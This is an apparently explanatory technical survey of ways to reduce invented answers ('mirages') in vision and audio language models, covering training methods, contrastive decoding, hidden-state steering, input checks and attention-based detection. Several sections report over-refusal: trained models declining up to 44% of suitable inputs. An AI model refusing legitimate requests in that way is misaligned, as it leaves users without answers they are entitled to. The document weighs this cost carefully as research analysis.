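Ahmed and colleagues tried TIDE on ten models and trained three of them more than once, for a total of 15 configurations. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of unsuitable pictures before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The training also made one model much less sensitive to the prompt. Telling the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly had doubled its mirage rate, but the same instruction raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

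The effect carried over to new subjects. When the researchers left one of the ten subjects out of training and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training covered all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark with its own set of wrong pictures, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy hardly changed.

TIDE didn't improve results on HallusionBench, where the pictures match the questions. It therefore addresses unsuitable pictures, not invented details in suitable ones. Its tests also don't include requests without a picture. Since a model can handle a blank picture and a missing one differently, a developer worried about failed uploads should add examples without a picture.

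### What the theorem covers

TIDE comes with a theorem about a loss that rewards a model for using the picture. For each picture $v$, it measures how much the picture raises the log-probability of the right answer $a$ to question $q$, compared with a blank picture:

$$\mathcal{A}(v) = \log p_\theta(a \mid q, v) - \log p_\theta(a \mid q, \varnothing)$$

The loss then compares the right picture $v_0$ with $K-1$ wrong ones:

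$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp \mathcal{A}(v_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \exp \mathcal{A}(v_k)}\right]$$

A model that ignores the picture gives all $K$ pictures the same score, so its loss is $\log K$, the same as guessing which picture is right. If the picture carries any information about the answer, a model that uses it can do better. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model cannot minimise the sum of this loss and the ordinary one if it ignores the picture.

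TIDE's final recipe doesn't use this loss. Its first stage scores the similarity between a question and a picture without considering the answer, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the evidence for TIDE comes from its experiments. Training a model with the loss from the theorem lowered its mirage rate only from 75.9% to 71.8%. The blank-picture term is the same in all $K$ scores and cancels out, so the model doesn't learn from this loss what to write when it has no evidence.

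Those experiments also leave doubts about the first stage. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In one comparison, the same model trained with only the second stage produced mirages for 6.1% of unsuitable pictures and wrongly declined 22.2% of suitable ones, compared with 6.0% and 29.2% after both stages. Using both stages did better on MMStar, with a mirage rate of 5.2% against 7.3% for the second stage alone, but a developer could reasonably start with the second stage, which is simpler.

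### Which examples the model needs

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on different sets of examples to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the mirage rate for each kind of unsuitable picture and the false abstention rate, which is the share of suitable pictures that the model declined.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, different field | False abstention |
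|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and same-field wrong | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Right and different-field wrong | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Right, blank and random wrong | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
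| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The last row shows the result of testing whether practice at refusing is enough. The training data contained as many refusals as the full recipe, but they were responses to questions that no picture could answer, such as when the photograph was taken. The mirage rate rose for all three kinds of unsuitable picture, so the model evidently has to train on unsuitable pictures to learn to decline them.

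The wrong pictures can be picked at random, since random ones worked as well as those chosen by field. But the model does need examples of each kind of fault, because this kind of training has so far generalised well to new subjects and poorly to new kinds of bad input. Training on blank pictures did not help models handle wrong ones, and THUD's training on timing did little to help them handle silence.

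### Why wrong pictures from the same field stay hardest

A model can recognise a black picture without reading the question. It can often reject a picture from a different field by its general type, such as a photograph of a street sign paired with a question about a liver scan. A wrong picture from the same field passes both checks, so the model has to compare the picture's details with the question.

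Sometimes a model can't detect a wrong image from its details. Almost any chest X-ray fits a question about whether the heart is enlarged, and nothing in the question or the picture shows that the X-ray belongs to another patient. A model that can't tell the right X-ray from the wrong one has to answer for both or decline both, so it can produce fewer mirages only by also refusing more questions about the right X-ray.

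An earlier version of TIDE shows this pattern. The table compares its two kinds of error in six subject areas, with 39 questions in each.

| Subject | Same-field wrong pictures answered | Right pictures declined |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVQA chest X-rays | 59% | 33% |
| VQA-RAD radiology | 56% | 15% |
| Pathology | 33% | 49% |
| Microscopy | 31% | 8% |
| Scanned documents | 8% | 5% |
| Text in photographs | 5% | 0% |

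If a model couldn't tell right pictures from wrong ones at all, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 92% for ReXVQA but only 13% for documents, where a question about a particular invoice or report usually mentions something that another page lacks. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. For X-rays, checking that the patient identifier on the file matches the one in the request should be more reliable than further training.

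### The cost in refusals

Ahmed and colleagues ran the full recipe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. The results varied widely.

| Training run | Mirages, all unsuitable pictures | Mirages, same-field wrong pictures | False abstention | Accuracy with the right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 37.5% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
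| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 35.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 15.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Seed 3 | 12.1% | 30.9% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

The runs with the fewest mirages also declined suitable pictures most often. Seed 0 declined very few suitable pictures, but its handling of wrong pictures from the same field hardly improved. The rate of false abstention, where a model declines a suitable picture, can go well above the 25.0% in this table. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate in the whole study, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of suitable pictures.

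*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) notes that research on visual question answering treats abstention as a trade-off between coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. TIDE's training runs seem to differ mostly in where they fall on one such trade-off.

A developer who controls how the model generates text can change that position after training. Both of TIDE's refusal sentences begin with the same token, so adding a constant to that token's score makes refusals more likely, and subtracting one makes them less likely. On the development questions, subtracting a constant lowered seed 2's false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. Seed 0, adjusted to the same level of false abstention, had a mirage rate of 11.9%. The adjustment reduced the gap between the two seeds' mirage rates from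 8.1 points to 1.6, so the seed mainly affected how readily the model refused, not how well it recognised unsuitable pictures.

### When fewer mirages are worth more refusals

The right balance depends on how often users' inputs are unsuitable. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests and has to choose between seed 0 and seed 2, with the error rates in the table of training runs. If $p$ is the share of unsuitable inputs, $M$ the mirage rate and $F$ the rate of false abstention, then

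$$\text{mirages} = 10{,}000 \times p \times M \qquad \text{false refusals} = 10{,}000 \times (1 - p) \times F$$

| Unsuitable inputs | Mirages, seed 0 | Mirages, seed 2 | False refusals, seed 0 | False refusals, seed 2 | Extra refusals per mirage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 6 | 347 | 2,475 | 248 |
| 10% | 144 | 58 | 315 | 2,250 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 720 | 290 | 175 | 1,250 | 2.5 |

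If 1% of inputs are unsuitable, the model trained with seed 2 prevents about nine mirages but wrongly refuses more than 2,100 extra requests. Few companies would accept that unless a mirage could do serious harm. The same model is much easier to justify if 50% of inputs are unsuitable.

To find the break-even point, the company has to decide how many false refusals are as bad as one mirage. If that number is $r$, seed 2 is the better choice when

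$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F_2 - F_0}{r\,(M_0 - M_2)} = \frac{21.5}{8.6\,r} = \frac{2.5}{r}$$

For $r = 10$, more than 20% of inputs would have to be unsuitable. For $r = 100$, which might suit a medical product, the threshold is about 2.4%.

Replacing the untrained model with seed 0 is a much easier decision. Even if only 1% of inputs are unsuitable, the switch reduces mirages from 45 to about 14 and adds only 89 false refusals, about three for each mirage avoided.

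A benchmark can favour the wrong model if its mix of inputs differs from the mix in use. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, three quarters of the inputs are unsuitable. If mirages and false refusals count equally, seed 2 has a slightly lower error rate on this test than seed 0, 10.6% against 11.7%. If only 1% of inputs were unsuitable, the error rates would be 24.8% for seed 2 and 3.6% for seed 0.

A false refusal sometimes replaces an answer that would have been wrong anyway. Between seed 0 and seed 2, false abstention rose by 21.5 points but accuracy fell by only 6.9, which suggests that this was true of about two thirds of the extra refusals. That may justify a smaller penalty per refusal and therefore a higher $r$.

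The break-even ratio also depends on the kind of unsuitable input. The mirage rates in this example are for equal numbers of blank, same-field and different-field pictures. If the only fault is a black image, seed 0 produces mirages for just 1.1% of them, and seed 2 would add thousands of refusals while preventing almost no mirages. If the only fault is a mix-up between patients' files, seed 2 lowers the mirage rate from 35.4% to 15.8%, and the break-even ratio falls from $2.5/r$ to about $1.1/r$. A developer should therefore check logs for which faults occur, and how often, before deciding how readily the model should decline.

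## Reducing invention without retraining

A deployer who can't retrain a model can still change its input, how it generates each word, and which of its answers reach the user. These methods differ in the model access and extra computation they need.

| Remedy | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the file before calling the model | The file | Almost none |
| Ask first whether the sound or object is present | The prompt | Up to one more call |
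| Subtract predictions made without the input | Scores for every candidate token | One to three more predictions per token |
| Alter the model's internal activity | The weights and the code that runs them | Extra passes through part of the model |
| Compare answers with and without the input | The ability to call the model | At least one more call |

### Checking the input

The simplest check is to count the files just before calling the model, since a picture can be lost after the upload. If no file has arrived, the program should ask the user for one instead of calling the model. Any line in the prompt such as "Number of attachments: 1" should come from this count, because a fixed template would include the line even when the picture is missing.

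The program can then check that the file has content. A picture is probably blank if nearly all its pixels have the same value, and a recording is probably silent if its level never rises above the microphone's own noise. The thresholds need testing on real files, since a simple check can wrongly flag a very dark photograph or a white page with one faint line as blank. These checks also can't detect a wrong file that has content, such as another patient's X-ray.

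A speech detector can prevent many invented transcripts by letting the program skip transcription when nobody is speaking. But detectors can miss faint speech, and a more sensitive setting that catches more of it also lets through more music and traffic. If the program cuts every stretch where the detector finds no voice, a quiet call for help from the next room may never reach the model. It is safer to keep the whole recording and give the model the detector's result as a note.

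A note that wrongly reports no speech could lead a model to deny a voice it would otherwise have reported, because models often follow a false transcript instead of the recording. The note should therefore state that the detector can miss quiet voices, and the deployer should test the model on faint speech with and without the note.

### Asking about presence first

A program can check the assumption in an implicit question by asking the explicit question first. It sends "Is a dog barking?" in a separate conversation, and sends "How far away is the dog?" only if the answer is yes.

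AHA-Eval's explicit and implicit questions cover the same absent sounds, so its results set an upper limit on how many inventions the extra step would miss. Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of plausible absent sounds in written questions would fall from 71% to at most 22%, and Audio Flamingo 3's from 89% to at most 16%. The step would hardly help R1-AQA, which accepted about 80% even in explicit questions.

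The step also blocks valid questions when the model fails to recognise a real sound. In the HalluAudio benchmark, Audio Flamingo 3 confirmed only 27% of the sounds that were present, so most questions about real sounds would never reach the second stage. The step would work much better for Qwen2.5-Omni, which confirmed 88% of the sounds that were present and whose acceptance of plausible absent sounds would fall from 79% to at most 28%. The two benchmarks use different clips, so a deployer should measure both rates on the same recordings before adopting the step.

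A single prompt can ask a model to classify a picture and answer a question about it. When Miah and colleagues tried this, it seemed to help the stronger models much more than several weaker ones.

The prompt should also allow an answer such as "not audible" or "no image". In OpenAI's missing-chart test, GPT-5.2 invented far fewer answers when the format allowed it to object, but it still answered more than half of the questions.

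A prompt shouldn't state that an input exists, or tell the model to rely on the visual evidence, unless the program has checked that the input arrived.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses each token. The model makes one prediction with the real input and another with a degraded version, such as a noisy or masked picture. Software then strengthens whatever the real input changed. If $q$ is the question and $y$ a candidate token, the new score is

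$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid \text{input}, q) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid \text{degraded input}, q)$$

A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a video shows a hammer, the soundtrack contains no hammering, and the user asks whether a hammer is audible. With hypothetical scores and $\alpha = 1$, the model chooses between "yes" and "no" as follows.

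| Prediction | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the soundtrack | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Without the soundtrack | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Combined | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 38% |

The soundtrack had made "no" more likely, but not enough to change the answer. The subtraction enlarges that shift, so the answer becomes "no".

Contrastive decoding does nothing if the model ignores its input completely or never received the picture. If the soundtrack makes no difference, for example, the first two rows are identical, and the third matches them.

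It can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose the hammering is real but faint, and "yes" leads "no" by 1.0 with the soundtrack and by 1.5 without it. With $\alpha = 1$ the lead shrinks to 0.5 and the answer stays right, but with $\alpha = 2.5$ it becomes −0.25 and the model wrongly answers "no".

Video adds a further problem. Degrading the picture and subtracting the resulting prediction strengthens whatever the picture contributed, including the false expectation of hammering when the question is about sound. *MAD*, a method from January 2026, is meant to avoid this by asking the model whether the question needs audio, video or both. It converts the model's scores for those three answers into weights, which it uses to combine four predictions for every token.

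For a question that needs only sound, with all the weight on audio and the strength used in the paper, the combination is

$$2L_{\text{both}} + L_{\text{picture}} + 3.5L_{\text{sound}} - 2.5L_{\text{neither}}$$

where each $L$ is the logit with only the named inputs intact. The largest weight goes to the prediction made from the sound with a degraded picture, so the hammer on screen has less influence.

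The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this method and two earlier ones. The first extends Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) to sound by subtracting all three degraded predictions equally. The second, Audio-Visual Contrastive Decoding (AVCD), masks parts of the inputs that have less influence on the model.

| Model | Method | CMM | AVHBench, sounds suggested by the picture | AVHBench, sights suggested by the sound |
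|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV | None | 73.5 | 75.7 | 79.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2-AV | Extended VCD | 76.4 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| VideoLLaMA2-AV | AVCD | 75.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| VideoLLaMA2-AV | MAD | 81.3 | 79.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 72.7 | 73.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Extended VCD | 72.8 | 70.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVCD | 73.3 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MAD | 81.4 | 78.7 | 84.4 |

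Extended VCD made VideoLLaMA2-AV almost ten points worse on sounds suggested by the picture, as one would expect if it strengthened the picture's influence. MAD raised CMM scores by about eight points for both models. Its gains were smaller on AVHBench, where its average for VideoLLaMA2-AV was nearly the same as AVCD's (79.4% against 79.3%).

Asking which input matters accounts for only about a quarter of VideoLLaMA2-AV's 7.8-point gain on CMM. With equal weights for every question, the model still reached 79.4%, so the rest of the gain came from combining the four predictions. The method also raised the model's scores on three ordinary audio-visual benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

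These results are accuracy scores, so they don't show whether the models invented fewer sounds or denied fewer real ones. The researchers chose the strength using 100 examples from each dataset, so a deployer would have to tune it again for other material.

Contrastive decoding is poorly suited to cases where the misleading content is in the recording itself. Huang and colleagues tried an audio version on VoxParadox, where a speaker's words contradict the sound of the voice. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 12.3% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 21.2% to 20.6% for Kimi-Audio, but rose from 7.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The method subtracts the model's predictions without the recording from its predictions with it, which strengthens the influence of both the voice and the misleading words.

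### Steering the question's hidden states

A deployer who runs an open model can also change its hidden states while it processes a prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Devils in Question Relay*, looked for the best place to do this in models that take video with sound. They first tested whether Qwen2.5-Omni could tell which input a question was about. Given only the question's text, it correctly identified sound or picture 99.85% of the time, so its errors don't come from misunderstanding which input the user means.

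They then blocked attention in different parts of the model. When a visible piano led the model to report piano music, information about the piano had usually entered the hidden states of the question's tokens. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the misleading input raised the right answer's score more than blocking the final token before the answer from attending to it. This held at every layer they tested, from the 10th to the 20th.

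Their remedy, source-conditioned relay steering, has four steps:

1. Ask the model, from the question's text alone, whether the answer should come from the sound or the picture.
2. Run the first 21 to 25 layers three times on the full input. One run is normal, one keeps the question's tokens from drawing on the irrelevant input, and one keeps them from drawing on the relevant input.
3. At each question token, subtract the third run's hidden state from the second's, and add the scaled difference to the normal one.
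4. Run the remaining layers and generate the answer.

If $h_i$ is the normal hidden state of a question token and $\Delta h_i$ the difference, the new state is

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h_i \rVert}\,\Delta h_i$$

The fraction scales the correction to the same length as the original state, so that it is neither negligible nor overwhelming. The table shows accuracy in percent. The CMM averages here leave out the questions about expectations from language, so they differ from the CMM scores in the previous table.

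| Model | CMM, original | CMM, MAD | CMM, steering | AVHBench, original | AVHBench, MAD | AVHBench, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV | 75.9 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.4 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 79.2 | 83.6 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 81.4 |

Steering did best in every comparison, although its 1.3-point lead over MAD for Qwen3-Omni on AVHBench could be due to chance. The CMM results may also be slightly inflated, because for the first two models they match the best result from five depths that the researchers tried on CMM itself.

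Zhang and colleagues gave models videos with mismatched soundtracks and asked them to describe only the sound. Steering reduced the false content that came from the picture but did not make the descriptions of the sound much better. For VideoLLaMA2-AV, the score for overlap with captions of the irrelevant picture fell from 20.2 to 12.8, while the score for matching captions of the real sound rose only from 13.9 to 14.4. Qwen2.5-Omni's picture score fell less, and its sound score did not improve.

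The method assumes that each question depends on only one input, either audio or video. The answer to "What is the man saying about the car on screen?" depends on both, so blocking either one could remove necessary evidence.

### Amplifying neurons in the audio encoder

The neuron amplification that Huang and colleagues published in July 2026 acts earlier, on the audio encoder. It scores each neuron by how much higher its activation peaks on the recording than on noise:

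$$s_i = \max_t a_i^{\text{real}}(t) - \max_t a_i^{\text{noise}}(t)$$

It then multiplies the activations of the highest-scoring neurons by 12 or 16. Amplifying only 50 to 200 neurons, at most about 0.12% of those in the encoder, was enough for the three models. The extra runs take little compute because the encoder has roughly 0.6 billion parameters, compared with about 7 billion in the language model.

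The choice of neurons matters, since amplifying the same number of random ones left Audio Flamingo 3 at 13.2% on VoxParadox, compared with 38.8% for the selected ones. The settings also matter. Kimi-Audio scored 21.2% without amplification and between 11.8% and 30.9% with it, depending on how many neurons the researchers amplified and by how much. They chose the final settings on a separate set of 190 sarcastic clips, so the reported gains don't come from tuning on the test data.

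Amplification also raised the score of the version of Audio Flamingo 3 already trained for such questions, from 70.5% to 75.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from intonation, where accuracy rose from 15.5% to 56.0%.

This is weak evidence that the method reduces invented sounds, because every VoxParadox clip contains a real voice and the questions are about its properties. Amplifying the encoder's response could help a model detect a faint sound, or it could make the model report nonexistent sounds in a recording of a quiet room. In one printed example, Audio Flamingo 3 correctly changed its description of a speaker from female to male but also began describing the voice as angry, which can't be checked because the example has no emotion label. A deployer should run the room-tone and background-sound tests before using this method.

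### Comparing answers with and without the input

A deployer with no access to a model's internals can ask the same question with and without the picture, and flag the answer if it stays the same. *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reading heart tests that uses this comparison. The system combines three expert models, for electrocardiograms, heart ultrasound and heart MRI, under a program that divides up the questions and checks the answers.

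AshleyLab's software documentation, *MARCUS* (2026), describes a program that checks an expert model's answers by rewording each question three times and by asking it without the image. The program's confidence score rises when the answers to the reworded questions agree and when removing the image changes the answer. If the score is low, the program refuses to answer or adds a warning.

According to the documentation, the whole system had a mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. The developers also trained the expert models on heart data, so the system isn't a fixed model with a check added. But Asadi and colleagues report that the expert models alone still had mirage rates comparable to those of leading general models, and they credit the comparison for the drop to zero. They also say it preserved diagnostic accuracy.

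A rate of zero is less impressive if the test questions came without images. The program would then have compared two runs with identical inputs, found little difference and refused to answer. Simply checking whether an image was attached would have given much the same result. Blank images and images from the wrong patient would be a harder test. Neither Asadi and colleagues nor AshleyLab reports how often the system refuses to answer when given suitable images, which anyone deploying it would need to know before copying the design.

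The main drawback of the comparison is that a correct answer may also stay the same when the input is removed. Suppose a clinic sends 100 X-rays, 90 of them without a fracture, and asks whether each shows one. A model that reads every X-ray perfectly will answer no 90 times. If it also answers no whenever the X-ray is missing, the comparison will flag all 90 correct answers, even though the model used the X-rays.

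Benchmarks suggest this could happen often. GPT-5.1's mirage score of 71% on MicroVQA means that as many as 71% of its correct answers could have been the same in both runs. An unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the picture to produce it, so it is better to have a person review flagged answers than to refuse them automatically.

Comparing the probabilities of answers shows more than comparing the answers alone. If the probability of "no fracture" rises from 70% without the film to 99% with it, the film affected the model even though the answer stayed the same. A deployer without access to probabilities can run the question several times with and without the film and compare how often each answer appears. For standard questions, the deployer can also swap in a film with a known fracture. A model that still answers "no fracture" either isn't using the film or can't detect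 the fracture.

A changed answer doesn't prove grounding either, because invented answers can also vary between runs. If one run produces a request for the missing picture and the other produces a description of another patient's X-ray, the answers will differ greatly and the wrong description will pass.

### The Los Alamos attention score

Another run-time check looks for signs of invention inside a single run. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, propose the Prelim Attention Score, which they developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory. When a model names an object in a description, the score adds up the attention that goes to the words the model has already written:

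$$s_k = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} A^{(h)}(k,j)$$

Here $k$ is the position of the object's name, $m$ is the number of input tokens, $H$ is the number of attention heads in the layer, and $A^{(h)}(k,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$. The method uses the model's first layer. A high score suggests that the model inferred the object from its own text, for instance by adding a bottle after mentioning cups on a table.

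The researchers tested three older vision-language models with 7 billion parameters on more than 10,000 photographs. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random invented object gets a higher score than a random real one. The AUROC averaged 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for the best rival method, which measures attention to the picture, and 50% for guessing.

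They also tried a version of the run-time comparison that checked how the prediction changed when they replaced the picture with others. It reached 82.2% at best and needed up to 80 extra runs of the model for each prediction, one for each type of object in the dataset. The attention score needs no extra runs, only access to the attention weights.

An AUROC of 85% still means many false alarms when inventions are rare. If the scores for real and invented objects followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold could flag about 77% of the invented objects and 23% of the real ones. Among 1,000 object names, 100 of them invented, it would flag about 77 invented objects and 209 real ones.

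The score may also partly measure how late an object appears. A word near the end of a description has more earlier words to attend to, so its total will tend to be higher. If models invent more objects towards the end of long descriptions, position alone could predict some inventions. Attention to the user's instructions worked almost as well (84.7% against 84.8% on one dataset), which would make sense if length affected both. None of the five rival methods in the main comparison uses position alone.

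In *Seeing Or Guessing?*, a news release from the laboratory, Clark (2026) suggests that the score could eventually support checks in medical imaging and document analysis. The published tests cover only descriptions of everyday photographs, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave question answering to later work. One problem with using the formula there is that the first token of an answer has no earlier output to attend to, so its score is always zero. Clark says that a score closer to zero means an invention is less likely. A program that applied this rule to one-token answers would therefore accept every "yes", whether or not the model had used the picture.
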